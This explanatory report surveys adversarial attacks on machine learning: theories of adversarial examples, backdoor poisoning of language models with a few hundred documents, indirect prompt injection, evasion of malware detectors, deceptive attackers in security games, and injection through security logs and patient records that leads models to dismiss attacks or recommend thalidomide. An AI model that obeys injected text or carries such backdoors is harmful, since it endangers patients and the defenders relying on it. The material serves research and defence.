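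**Near-linearity.** Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the way many networks are built, from units that respond almost linearly because such units are easy to train. The arithmetic of the linear classifier therefore roughly applies to these networks. The success of the one-step attack supports this explanation, as does the finding that wrong answers persist as the change grows in the same direction, instead of appearing in isolated pockets. A very non-linear type of network, which responds strongly only near patterns it has learned, still got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but its confidence in those mistakes averaged only 1.2%.

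*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. The networks it examined are made of many linear pieces, and if the explanation is right, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lay on different pieces, and that the networks bent more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but a looser version may survive, since a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall.

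**High dimension.** A photograph has many thousands of features, each of which is a dimension. In many spaces with that many dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any region of reasonable size, an effect called concentration of measure. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) applied the idea to classifiers that had to tell two concentric spheres apart. The classifiers made very few errors, yet most points they got right were close to a point they got wrong.

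A theorem by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate, goes further. Suppose inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a given class. A random member of that class is then either misclassified already or within distance ε of an adversarial example, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube. The distance ε covers all features together, so a shift of 0.03 in each of 10,000 features gives ε = 3. With ε = 3 and U = 1, meaning the class is spread evenly, the chance of escaping is less than one in ten trillion.

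Real images are not spread evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the share of the space each class of images takes up shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. U therefore becomes so large that the formula gives a probability below zero, which predicts nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

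Yet the trend the theorem predicts does occur. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three sets of images, each at four resolutions, and measured the smallest change that let 90% of attacks succeed. As resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust networks fell by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures. Because the measure is squared, the typical change per pixel became between two and five times smaller. They don't settle whether the cause is the geometry of the data or how the networks are built. The linear explanation also predicts this trend, since more features give the attacker more small shifts to add up.

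**Predictive features that people do not use.** Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that models learn faint patterns that predict the right answer but can be reversed by a small change to the input. For two classes, with y equal to +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. The feature is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. Training for accuracy rewards every useful feature, robust or not.

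In their main experiment, they might take a photograph of a dog, change it very slightly so that an ordinary model classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, trained a new model on it, and tested that model on normal photographs with correct labels. Almost every training label looked wrong to a human, so the new model could do well on the test only by learning from the slight changes.

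| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The last result is the most striking because the visible content of the training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong label. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

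This explanation also accounts for attacks that transfer from one model to another, because models that learn from similar data will pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

Not every adversarial example exploits a pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues tested whether attacks on one network also changed the outputs of four others, which were identical except for their random starting values. If those outputs barely changed, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the first network rather than a pattern in the data.

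| Largest change per pixel, in brightness levels | Share of successful attacks to which the other four networks barely reacted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

The quirks were fragile. When Crawford and colleagues made examples to exploit them and then applied small flips, crops and rotations, the network returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. A defence tested only against tiny changes might therefore fix the quirks without solving the larger problem.

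People can apparently perceive some of the features that lead a model to mislabel an adversarial image, even if they don't rely on those features themselves. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts experiments in which people tried to guess the label a machine had given an adversarial image. They performed well above chance for most of the images.

Removing the fragile patterns also doesn't make a model classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues showed their 1,008 images to 60 people and asked them to choose between two labels for each one. On images designed to make a given classifier disagree with another, the classifier matched a person's choice about half the time, as guessing would. The majority choice of other people matched that person's choice at least 85% of the time.

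A newer explanation is **superposition**, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features overlap slightly and interfere. In normal use, few features are active at once and the interference is small. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, and the interference adds up as the small shifts do in the linear classifier.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, and only indirectly.

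*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this work with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi used a similar toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them. But the weak features had one-thirtieth the strength of the others, a much cleaner division than real data would have.

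*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. The same seems true of the other explanations, which describe different parts of the process, from the patterns in the data to the way small changes add up inside the network. The experiment with mislabelled pictures is the strongest single piece of evidence, and it suggests that part of the weakness comes from information that makes models accurate.

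### Poisoning and backdoors

Many organisations train models on data that outsiders can influence, such as web pages, customer feedback or recent payments. A thief might poison a fraud screen's training data by making a series of small, legitimate purchases that share some unusual detail, so that the screen learns to treat the detail as a sign of a good customer. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning that affects chosen inputs, and treat backdoors as another type.

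To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds training examples in which a trigger, such as a rare phrase, always appears with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns the connection but behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. Standard accuracy tests will miss the backdoor because the test cases do not contain the trigger. In theory, some backdoors can escape every practical test.

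Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant across model sizes. For their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model learned from about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

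The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. For the two smallest model sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the output had noticeably degraded.

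The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which for this model would be roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text they are trained on. The attacker probably also benefits because the trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, so the clean text contains no counterexamples, however much of it there is.

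The planted behaviour, producing nonsense after a rare phrase, was close to harmless, and users would notice it at once. The team chose it because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. The largest current models are also far bigger than 13 billion parameters.

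They also tested a more dangerous behaviour. They fine-tuned (gave extra training to) two existing models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder to reach than the public web.

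Given this study, developers can no longer assume that a large quantity of training data will dilute an attack, and one person could produce a few hundred web pages. However, the study does not show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model.

### Why language models confuse data with instructions

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. When a company builds a product on one, its software usually joins the company's instructions, the user's request and any documents or web pages into a single sequence, and the model processes all of it in the same way.

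*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve them. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may follow the line as an instruction. The applicant doesn't need access to the recruiter's system or knowledge of the model. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the text in something the model will read later.

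The problem resembles an older one called SQL injection, which also comes from mixing data with instructions. Many websites control their databases with a language called SQL. If a programmer carelessly builds a command by pasting in a visitor's words, a visitor who types SQL into a name field can make the database run it.

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the database a command with blanks in it, and the database works out the command's structure. The visitor's input then fills the blanks, where the database can treat it only as values, not as part of the command.

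David C argues that the comparison fails here because a language model has no blanks of this kind. Developers can put markers around a document, train the model to give their instructions priority, or scan for suspicious text. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the model has learned to follow them but no rule forces it to. Blocking known attack phrases doesn't work well either, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

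People also receive instructions and information in the same language, and usually tell them apart. A model might learn to do so too, perhaps with few errors, but its design rules out a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives. Even a perfect marker separating instructions from information would leave hard cases, because useful documents often should affect what the model does. For example, an assistant that arranges meetings has to act on the time proposed in an email without following every other instruction in it.

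David C therefore prefers a comparison with the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and expects some risk to remain. The harm from a successful injection depends on what the model can do. A model that only scores CVs can produce a bad score, whereas an AI agent that can send email and open private files may send those files to the attacker.

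## What happens when AI is used to guard something?

Malware detectors and fraud screens routinely face attacks, and the attackers keep changing their methods. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) compared the text strings that detectors use as evidence, such as the names of permissions and functions, in Android apps from 2021 and from mid-2022 to 2024. They found that 85% of the distinct strings in the later apps never appeared in the 2021 ones. A detector trained in 2021 has to handle all of this change, much of which comes from honest developers.

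A guard's mistakes also teach its opponents what works. A thief whose stolen card is accepted knows at once what kind of purchase to repeat, while the bank may not learn of the fraud until the cardholder complains. A poacher who finds a snare undisturbed learns something about the rangers' routes, and the rangers may never know the snare was there. Their records then show no poaching in that area, and a model trained on them will send patrols elsewhere.

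### Malware has to keep working

An attacker trying to fool an image classifier can alter any pixel, but a malware author has less freedom because the altered program must still run and do its harm. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a study of malware analysis, gives this as a reason to test malware detectors differently from image classifiers. Intruders face a similar limit on how they can alter network traffic.

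Many malware detectors judge a program by a list of features that other software extracts from it, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. An attacker with a copy of the detector can calculate a list that would pass, but it may not match any working program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that gradient methods such as FGSM therefore cannot be used directly on program files, and that attackers who modify the files themselves almost always do so without knowledge of the detector's internals.

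The same constraint pushes attackers to add to an app rather than delete from it, because deleting code may break the malware but adding harmless material usually won't. Suppose a detector adds up points for an app's features and blocks any app that scores above zero. A malicious app scores 2.0, and each added feature typical of legitimate apps lowers the score by 0.1. After the attacker adds 21 such features, the score is −0.1 and the app gets through with all its malicious code intact.

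Herzog and colleagues trace this trick to work by Lowd and Meek more than 20 years ago, which showed that spammers could get past filters by adding words common in legitimate email. Other researchers later used it against working products. Liang and colleagues evaded the classifier that Google's Chrome browser used at the time to spot phishing pages, and Šrndić and Laskov added content to malicious PDF files until their scores from a detector called PDFrate fell from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

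Adding code from harmless apps to malware can still get it past recent detectors. Herzog and colleagues tested 12 published Android malware detectors and several of their own on 224,965 Google Play apps. Their attackers could add up to 100 fragments of harmless apps' code to each piece of malware but couldn't remove anything. The researchers used each fragment's known effect on an app's features instead of building and running every altered app. The table gives the average attack success rate against the 13 detectors whose scores an added feature could lower, counting only malware that the detector caught before the attack. The designers of two of these detectors had tried to make them resist such additions.

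| What the attacker does | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Adds random fragments, without knowing which features the detector uses | 62.3% |
| Adds random fragments that change at least one feature the detector uses | 82.8% |
| Does the same, but keeps a fragment only if the detector's score drops | 89.5% |
| Runs a more structured search guided by the detector's scores | 61.3% |
| Uses full knowledge of the model to pick the best fragment each time | 96.4% |

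An attacker with full knowledge beat nine of the 11 published detectors in this group every time. The 62.3% in the first row is more worrying for a defender, because that attacker needs no expertise, only a supply of harmless code and a way to check the detector's verdict.

### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Herzog and colleagues also tested detectors that are monotone, which means that adding features can never lower the score. If S is an app's set of features and o is whatever the attacker adds, then

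score(S ∪ o) ≥ score(S)

The simplest way to do this is to forbid negative weights. Herzog and colleagues' detector, MalSets, evaluates each feature separately on 200 scales, keeps only the highest value on each scale, and combines those values using weights that cannot be negative. Adding a feature can therefore raise a value but cannot lower one. None of the five attacks got malware past a monotone detector.

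The drawback is that nothing can count in an app's favour. A messaging app and a fraudulent one may both ask for permission to send texts. An ordinary detector can clear the messaging app because of its innocent features, but a monotone detector has to ignore them. Herzog and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged apps that are malware. Making three older designs monotone cut their F1 scores by 23%, 37% and 65%. MalSets scored 38.4, against 48.1 for a version without the monotone restriction.

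Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how attackers behave. In one experiment, analysts labelled 400 uncertain apps each month, the detectors were retrained on them, and the attacker altered every piece of malware. Retraining cut the attack success rate against the unrestricted version from 96.5% to 24.5%, and its F1 score was 36.7, only slightly below the 38.4 of MalSets. When the attacker kept adding fragments until the detector's confidence was too high for the app to be sent to an analyst, the unrestricted version's score dropped to 30.3, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. The restriction therefore lowers the F1 score by about ten points when nobody attacks and raises it by two to eight when all malware is altered, which makes it hard to justify for an app store that faces few attackers of this kind.

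The guarantee also covers only additions, not attacks that remove or disguise malicious features, and Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker could still poison the training data. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found a similar gap in Windows malware detectors that update themselves as malware changes. Defences built for either of the two attacks it tested, PGD and MalGuise, gave no protection against the other.

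### Security games

Many guards protect places, and there are usually too few of them. An airport may have eight terminals and only a few dog teams. If the teams follow a fixed timetable, anyone who watches for two weeks will know when each terminal is unguarded.

A security game is a mathematical model of this problem. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, set it out as follows. A defender has some number of guards and a larger number of targets, and chooses a probability c of covering each target. The attacker then picks one target. If the defender's payoff is r when the attack meets a guard and p when it does not, the defender's expected payoff is

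c · r + (1 − c) · p

The attacker has payoffs too, and prefers an unguarded target. The attacker can learn the patrol probabilities by watching long enough, but cannot know where the guards will be on a particular day. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender commits to the coverage that gives the defender the best expected result, given that the attacker will then choose the target that is best for the attacker. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the equilibrium has the attacker pick the one the defender prefers. The defender can make that target the attacker's best choice by guarding it very slightly less.

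A random patrol computed in this way does not need to be secret. Only the day's draw does.

### ARMOR and its successors

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on this model, ARMOR, in August 2007. It assigns vehicle checkpoints to the roads into the airport and dog teams to the terminals, as Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) describe in *Security Applications*. Security experts estimate how much each outcome would matter to each side. The program then solves the game and draws a schedule at random from the solution. Officers can change the schedule if they have new intelligence. They rarely did, but Pita and colleagues say the option was important for winning the police's confidence.

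The Federal Air Marshals Service started a pilot of a similar program, IRIS, in October 2009 for a much larger problem. There are about 10⁴¹ ways to assign 20 marshals to 1,000 flights, according to *Game Theory and Security*, lecture slides by Tambe (2022), one of the field's founders. No computer can list them all, so IRIS starts with a few assignments and repeatedly adds the one that would improve the schedule most, until none would improve it. The US Coast Guard used another related program, PROTECT, for port patrols from 2011 to 2017.

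It is hard to say how much safer these programs made anyone. Los Angeles police reported more arrests for drugs and concealed firearms after ARMOR arrived, but the program was meant to deter terrorists, and nobody can count the attacks it deterred. Pita and colleagues add that agencies keep security data secret, that it would be unethical to give some travellers worse protection for an experiment, and that the number of planned attacks changes for unrelated reasons. Tambe reports that the defender's expected utility in Boston rose 350% after PROTECT. The new patrols were therefore much better by the game's own measure, but that measure is only as accurate as the payoffs people put into it.

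### PAWS and the prediction of poaching

Terrorist attacks are too rare to learn from, so ARMOR's designers had to ask experts what an attacker would want. But poachers strike often and leave wire snares, which gives rangers data. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) uses past patrol records to predict where snares will be, and so where rangers should go. It divides a park into one-kilometre squares and uses features such as animal density, slope, and distance to roads, rivers and villages.

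Patrol records are more reliable when rangers find a snare than when they find none, because rangers can miss snares, especially on a short visit. PAWS therefore trains several classifiers on records filtered by how much effort the rangers put in, then combines their predictions.

In an early field test of PAWS, rangers visited two areas of nine square kilometres that they had seldom patrolled, and found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares. Tambe reports that rangers in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary found 521 snares a month with PAWS in 2019, up from 101 a month in 2018. The increase is encouraging, but this wasn't a controlled comparison, since poachers may have set more snares in 2019 or rangers may have spent more hours looking. By 2022 the developers were making PAWS available through SMART, a platform that Tambe's slides associate with 800 national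 parks.

A more accurate prediction of what an attacker values can produce a worse patrol. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three targets that matter equally to the defender, who has one guard. The attacker values them at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the best defence splits the guard's time between the two that the attacker values most. A model that estimates 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is badly wrong about the third target but still recommends the best defence. Another model's estimates are all nearly correct, but the one for the third target is slightly too high, and the model recommends a worse defence.

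Perrault and colleagues therefore trained a model to maximise the defender's expected result directly. In experiments with data from human players, the ordinary method predicted the attackers' behaviour 2 to 20% better by a standard measure, but gave the defender worse results.

### Deceiving a defender who learns

A defender who learns from attacks relies on data the attacker produces. Gan and colleagues use an example with one guard and two targets, A and B, to show how an attacker can exploit this.

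The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds and nothing if it fails. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B, and a failed attack is worth 0. The defender does not know the attacker's values and learns them by trying different patrols and observing which target the attacker chooses.

Suppose first that the attacker behaves honestly, always choosing the target that is really better for it. If the defender covers A with probability a and B with probability 1 − a, the attacker can expect 3(1 − a) from attacking A and a from attacking B. These are equal when a = 3/4. Covering A more would make the attacker switch to B, which would then have even less protection, and covering A less would let attacks on A succeed more often. So the defender chooses (3/4, 1/4). The attacker chooses A and succeeds a quarter of the time, which gives the defender an expected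 payoff of −1/4 and the attacker 3/4.

Now suppose the attacker pretends that A is worth only 1, and chooses targets accordingly while the defender is learning. The two targets appear equally attractive when 1 − a = a, so the defender settles on (1/2, 1/2). The attacker goes for A, as before, but succeeds half the time. The defender's result falls to −1/2 and the attacker's real gain doubles to 3/2. The defender can't detect the lie, because an attacker who truly valued the targets equally would behave the same way.

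Gan and colleagues prove that this outcome is typical. In any security game of this kind, an attacker who can fake any preferences has a best deception that leads the defender to a maximin strategy, which is the coverage with the best guaranteed result against any attacker. The defender could have calculated this strategy from the defender's own payoffs alone, so learning about the attacker achieved nothing. If the maximin strategy gives every target some protection but none full protection, every best deception leads to it.

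### Committing to a policy in advance

The deception works because the defender always chooses whichever patrol looks best given the latest data. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender instead commit in advance to a policy, a rule that assigns a patrol to each thing the defender might learn.

For example, the defender could announce that if the targets appear equally attractive, coverage will be 0.50 for A and 0.49 for B. An attacker who fakes equal preferences must then attack B to appear consistent, and gains only 0.51. The attacker would have gained 0.75 by being honest, so this lie is no longer worthwhile.

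| Attacker's behaviour | Coverage of A and B | Defender's result | Attacker's real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3/4, 1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Fakes equal preferences | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Fakes equal preferences against the policy | 1/2, 49/100 | −0.51 | 0.51 |

This rule alone is not enough, because the attacker could escape it by pretending to value A very slightly more than B. A full policy has to cover every preference the attacker might fake. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best policy when the list of possible attackers is finite, and under that policy the attacker does best by being honest. In randomly generated games, the defender usually lost little by ignoring deception. The loss was large when the list included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, but the best policy recovered much of it.

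The theory assumes a single patient attacker who keeps up the pretence indefinitely. Most poachers probably aren't like that, though an organised ivory gang might be. A hunter who needs meat this week has little reason to waste snares on distorting next year's model. The problem is more serious for software that learns from customers or network traffic, because one attacker can easily produce thousands of misleading examples.

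A newer approach to patrol planning accounts for possible errors in the model of the attacker. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) predicts poaching with a diffusion model, which can represent many different patterns of behaviour and is the type of model behind many image generators. On real poaching data, the diffusion model's mean squared error was 23.46, about 4% lower than the 24.40 for simple linear regression.

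The planner does not take this forecast at face value. It considers every pattern of poaching within a set distance of the forecast, and looks for the random patrol with the best result in the worst of those cases:

max over random patrols π of [min over patterns τ within distance ρ of the forecast of the defender's expected result]

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger ρ protects against larger errors but makes the patrols more cautious. The calculation alternates between finding the worst pattern for the current patrols and the best patrol for the patterns found so far, until neither step yields much improvement.

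Planning for every pattern within a set distance of the forecast should help when records are sparse or noisy. It is weaker against deliberate deception, because an attacker who shapes the records can move the forecast so far that the true pattern falls outside that distance.

### Language models that sort security alerts

Large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers for intruders. Detection software sends the team alerts, most of them false. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and found that simple rules caught 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. If analysts could tolerate only 100 a day, the same rules caught 1%. Sorting alerts, known as triage, is therefore an obvious job for a language model.

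The best evidence of a benefit comes from Microsoft's randomised trial of its own product, an AI agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 professional analysts 25 emails each. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they didn't have to read emails the agent had cleared. The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the trial's original set of 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious. The gain was still three to five times when the agent caught 80% of malicious emails and was right about 80% of those it flagged. Microsoft has since extended the agent, in preview, to some alerts about user accounts and cloud services.

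*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, warns against giving vendors' trials of their own products the same weight as independent evidence. It also describes a field study in which 45 analysts used GPT-4 for ten months. They mostly asked it to explain commands and help with writing, a more modest role than deciding which alerts to close.

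Bono's trial also tested what happens when the agent is wrong. The researchers planted malicious emails with a false verdict of "not malicious" and a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails an agent has cleared. That may be efficient, but an attacker would then need to fool only the agent.

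### Missed attacks without deception

Language models can do very well on alerts that come with the relevant evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 98 of 100 alerts in one test and 34 of 35 in another. But only five of the 35 were real attacks, and it caught four of them.

The task is harder when the model must find the evidence itself. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack and tools to search the logs. They tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, an older model. Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the 225 alerts that the attack itself caused, though nobody had tried to mislead the agents.

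A frequent mistake was to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30.3% when at least one search found something. An attacker who deletes logs, or acts where nobody keeps any, would benefit from this. Asking the agent to review its own decision made matters worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

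Tsegai and colleagues then split the work among agents. One agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the reasoning, and a judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This cut missed attacks to 3.1%, while analysts had to review 18.4% of alerts. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did nearly as well with the same arrangement. Much of the original weakness therefore came from the agents' design rather than the model.

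The difficulty remains with newer models. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models as agents investigating long, stealthy intrusions. On average, the agents collected enough evidence to prove only 44.3% of the attack steps that could be proved from the logs, and cited enough in their reports to prove 25.0%.

### Misleading the analyst's model through the logs

Security logs record what intruders do, so they include some text that intruders wrote. When someone tries to log in, for instance, the log stores the username they typed. A language model that reads the log also reads that text, which makes prompt injection easy. Most attackers have to plant their text somewhere and hope a model finds it, but here the defender's own software collects the text and gives it to the model.

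Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, with 120 malicious log entries in each experiment. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless, but false claims of authority did 68% of the time when the model had no special protection. The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries. Text that imitated the log system's format corrupted 96% of them, usually by leading the model to leave out or play down the attack. Software that only checks for a false "harmless" label would have missed almost all of these. The strongest defence cut the average success rate across all tasks and attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%.

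Stronger models are also vulnerable. In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) planted misleading text in logs, support tickets and other evidence, and asked four models to rate the severity of each alert. The table shows in how many of 64 cases each model rated an alert correctly with clean evidence but wrongly with the planted text. StateFence is their proposed defence.

| Model | No defence | StateFence |
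|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.9% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 25.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 6.3% |

Simply deleting suspicious text made all four models worse at this task. Claude's overall error rate under attack rose from 53% to 73%, probably because the filter also removed evidence of the attack. Filtering is unusually awkward in security work because a strange web address in a log may be both part of a trick and the clue an analyst needs. Most of StateFence's benefit came from fixed rules that override the model, such as one that rates any alert with signs of administrator-account abuse as critical.

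Dai and Guerra-Manzanares wrote these rules by hand for the kinds of incident they tested. Apart from a check with 12 cases, the attacks were not designed to beat the rules, so the results provide little evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who knows them.

Canale did test attackers who adapt. In the simulated company, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it was shown, but it also closed so many real alerts that 31 to 44% of the attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue. More attacks disappeared when attackers wrote innocent explanations into the logs. Extra training on past cases did not reliably help. In all six runs of one method, a small model became more likely to dismiss unfamiliar kinds of attack.

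The results improved when Canale limited what the model could decide. A fixed rule sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only when it was very confident. About 80% of the detected attacks then reached analysts whatever the model concluded. The model, Gemini 4, dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it, and an adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. But in three new simulations, the model dismissed four attacks.

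The whole system found 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. It found 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning, and real intruders can use those types.

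## What happens when AI makes or advises on critical decisions?

An AI system that drives a car or advises a doctor has fewer opponents than one used for security, but some people still gain if it gets a decision wrong. How they might attack it depends on what outsiders can change, which varies by field.

### Medicine

Early research on attacks against medical AI was mostly about images and financial motives. In 2019, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues showed in *Science* that a tiny change to a picture of a harmless mole could make a classifier label it malignant. They saw fraud as a likely motive. If an insurer relied on a program to confirm a diagnosis before paying, a dishonest clinic could alter its images and bill for unnecessary treatment.

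Other people, such as sellers of drugs and supplements, can gain from influencing a language model's advice. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Although such an advertisement is not an attack, a dishonest seller could influence models in the same way without the label. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* notes that attackers can also hide instructions from human readers in an image or its metadata.

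In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a small commercial model. In half of them, software altered the patient's message before it reached the model, adding either a recommendation tailored to the patient or fabricated research in favour of a dangerous drug. The model then recommended the unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. Two turns later, it still did so in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

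The researchers also tested three of the leading models of October 2025 on a single case, a pregnant woman with nausea. The attack aimed to make them recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. It succeeded in all five runs with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the models recommended the drug without an attack. This was a very small test, and all three models now have successors.

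The attacker in this last test had malicious code running in the patient's browser. Someone with that much access could probably rewrite the model's answer on the screen without fooling the model. The result matters more for what it implies about false text that reaches a model in other ways, such as through a patient's record.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested that case in *The Model Knows Better*. Their attacker adds one passage to the record, does not need to know the patient's condition, and does not see how the system responds. They used 591 questions from the American medical licensing exam and eight kinds of passage. Two kinds contained instructions for the model, and the other six were meant to persuade it. The table shows how often a passage turned a correct answer into the wrong answer the attacker wanted. In MDAgents and MedAgents, several copies of a model take the roles of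 clinicians and discuss the case, although MDAgents gives some cases to only one copy.

| System | Built on Qwen3.8-27B | Built on Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| MDAgents | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| MedAgents | 21.7% | Not reported |

Discussion helped a little with Qwen, but with Llama, MDAgents did worse than a single model. Every team member read the same false passage, so the team couldn't rely on outvoting one mistaken member. With Llama, most of the MDAgents team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one.

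Defences that look for suspicious instructions missed some of the persuasive passages. The best existing defence for each attack stopped both kinds of instruction in MDAgents. But a note that presents the wrong answer as expert consensus looks like something a clinician might have written, and such notes still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

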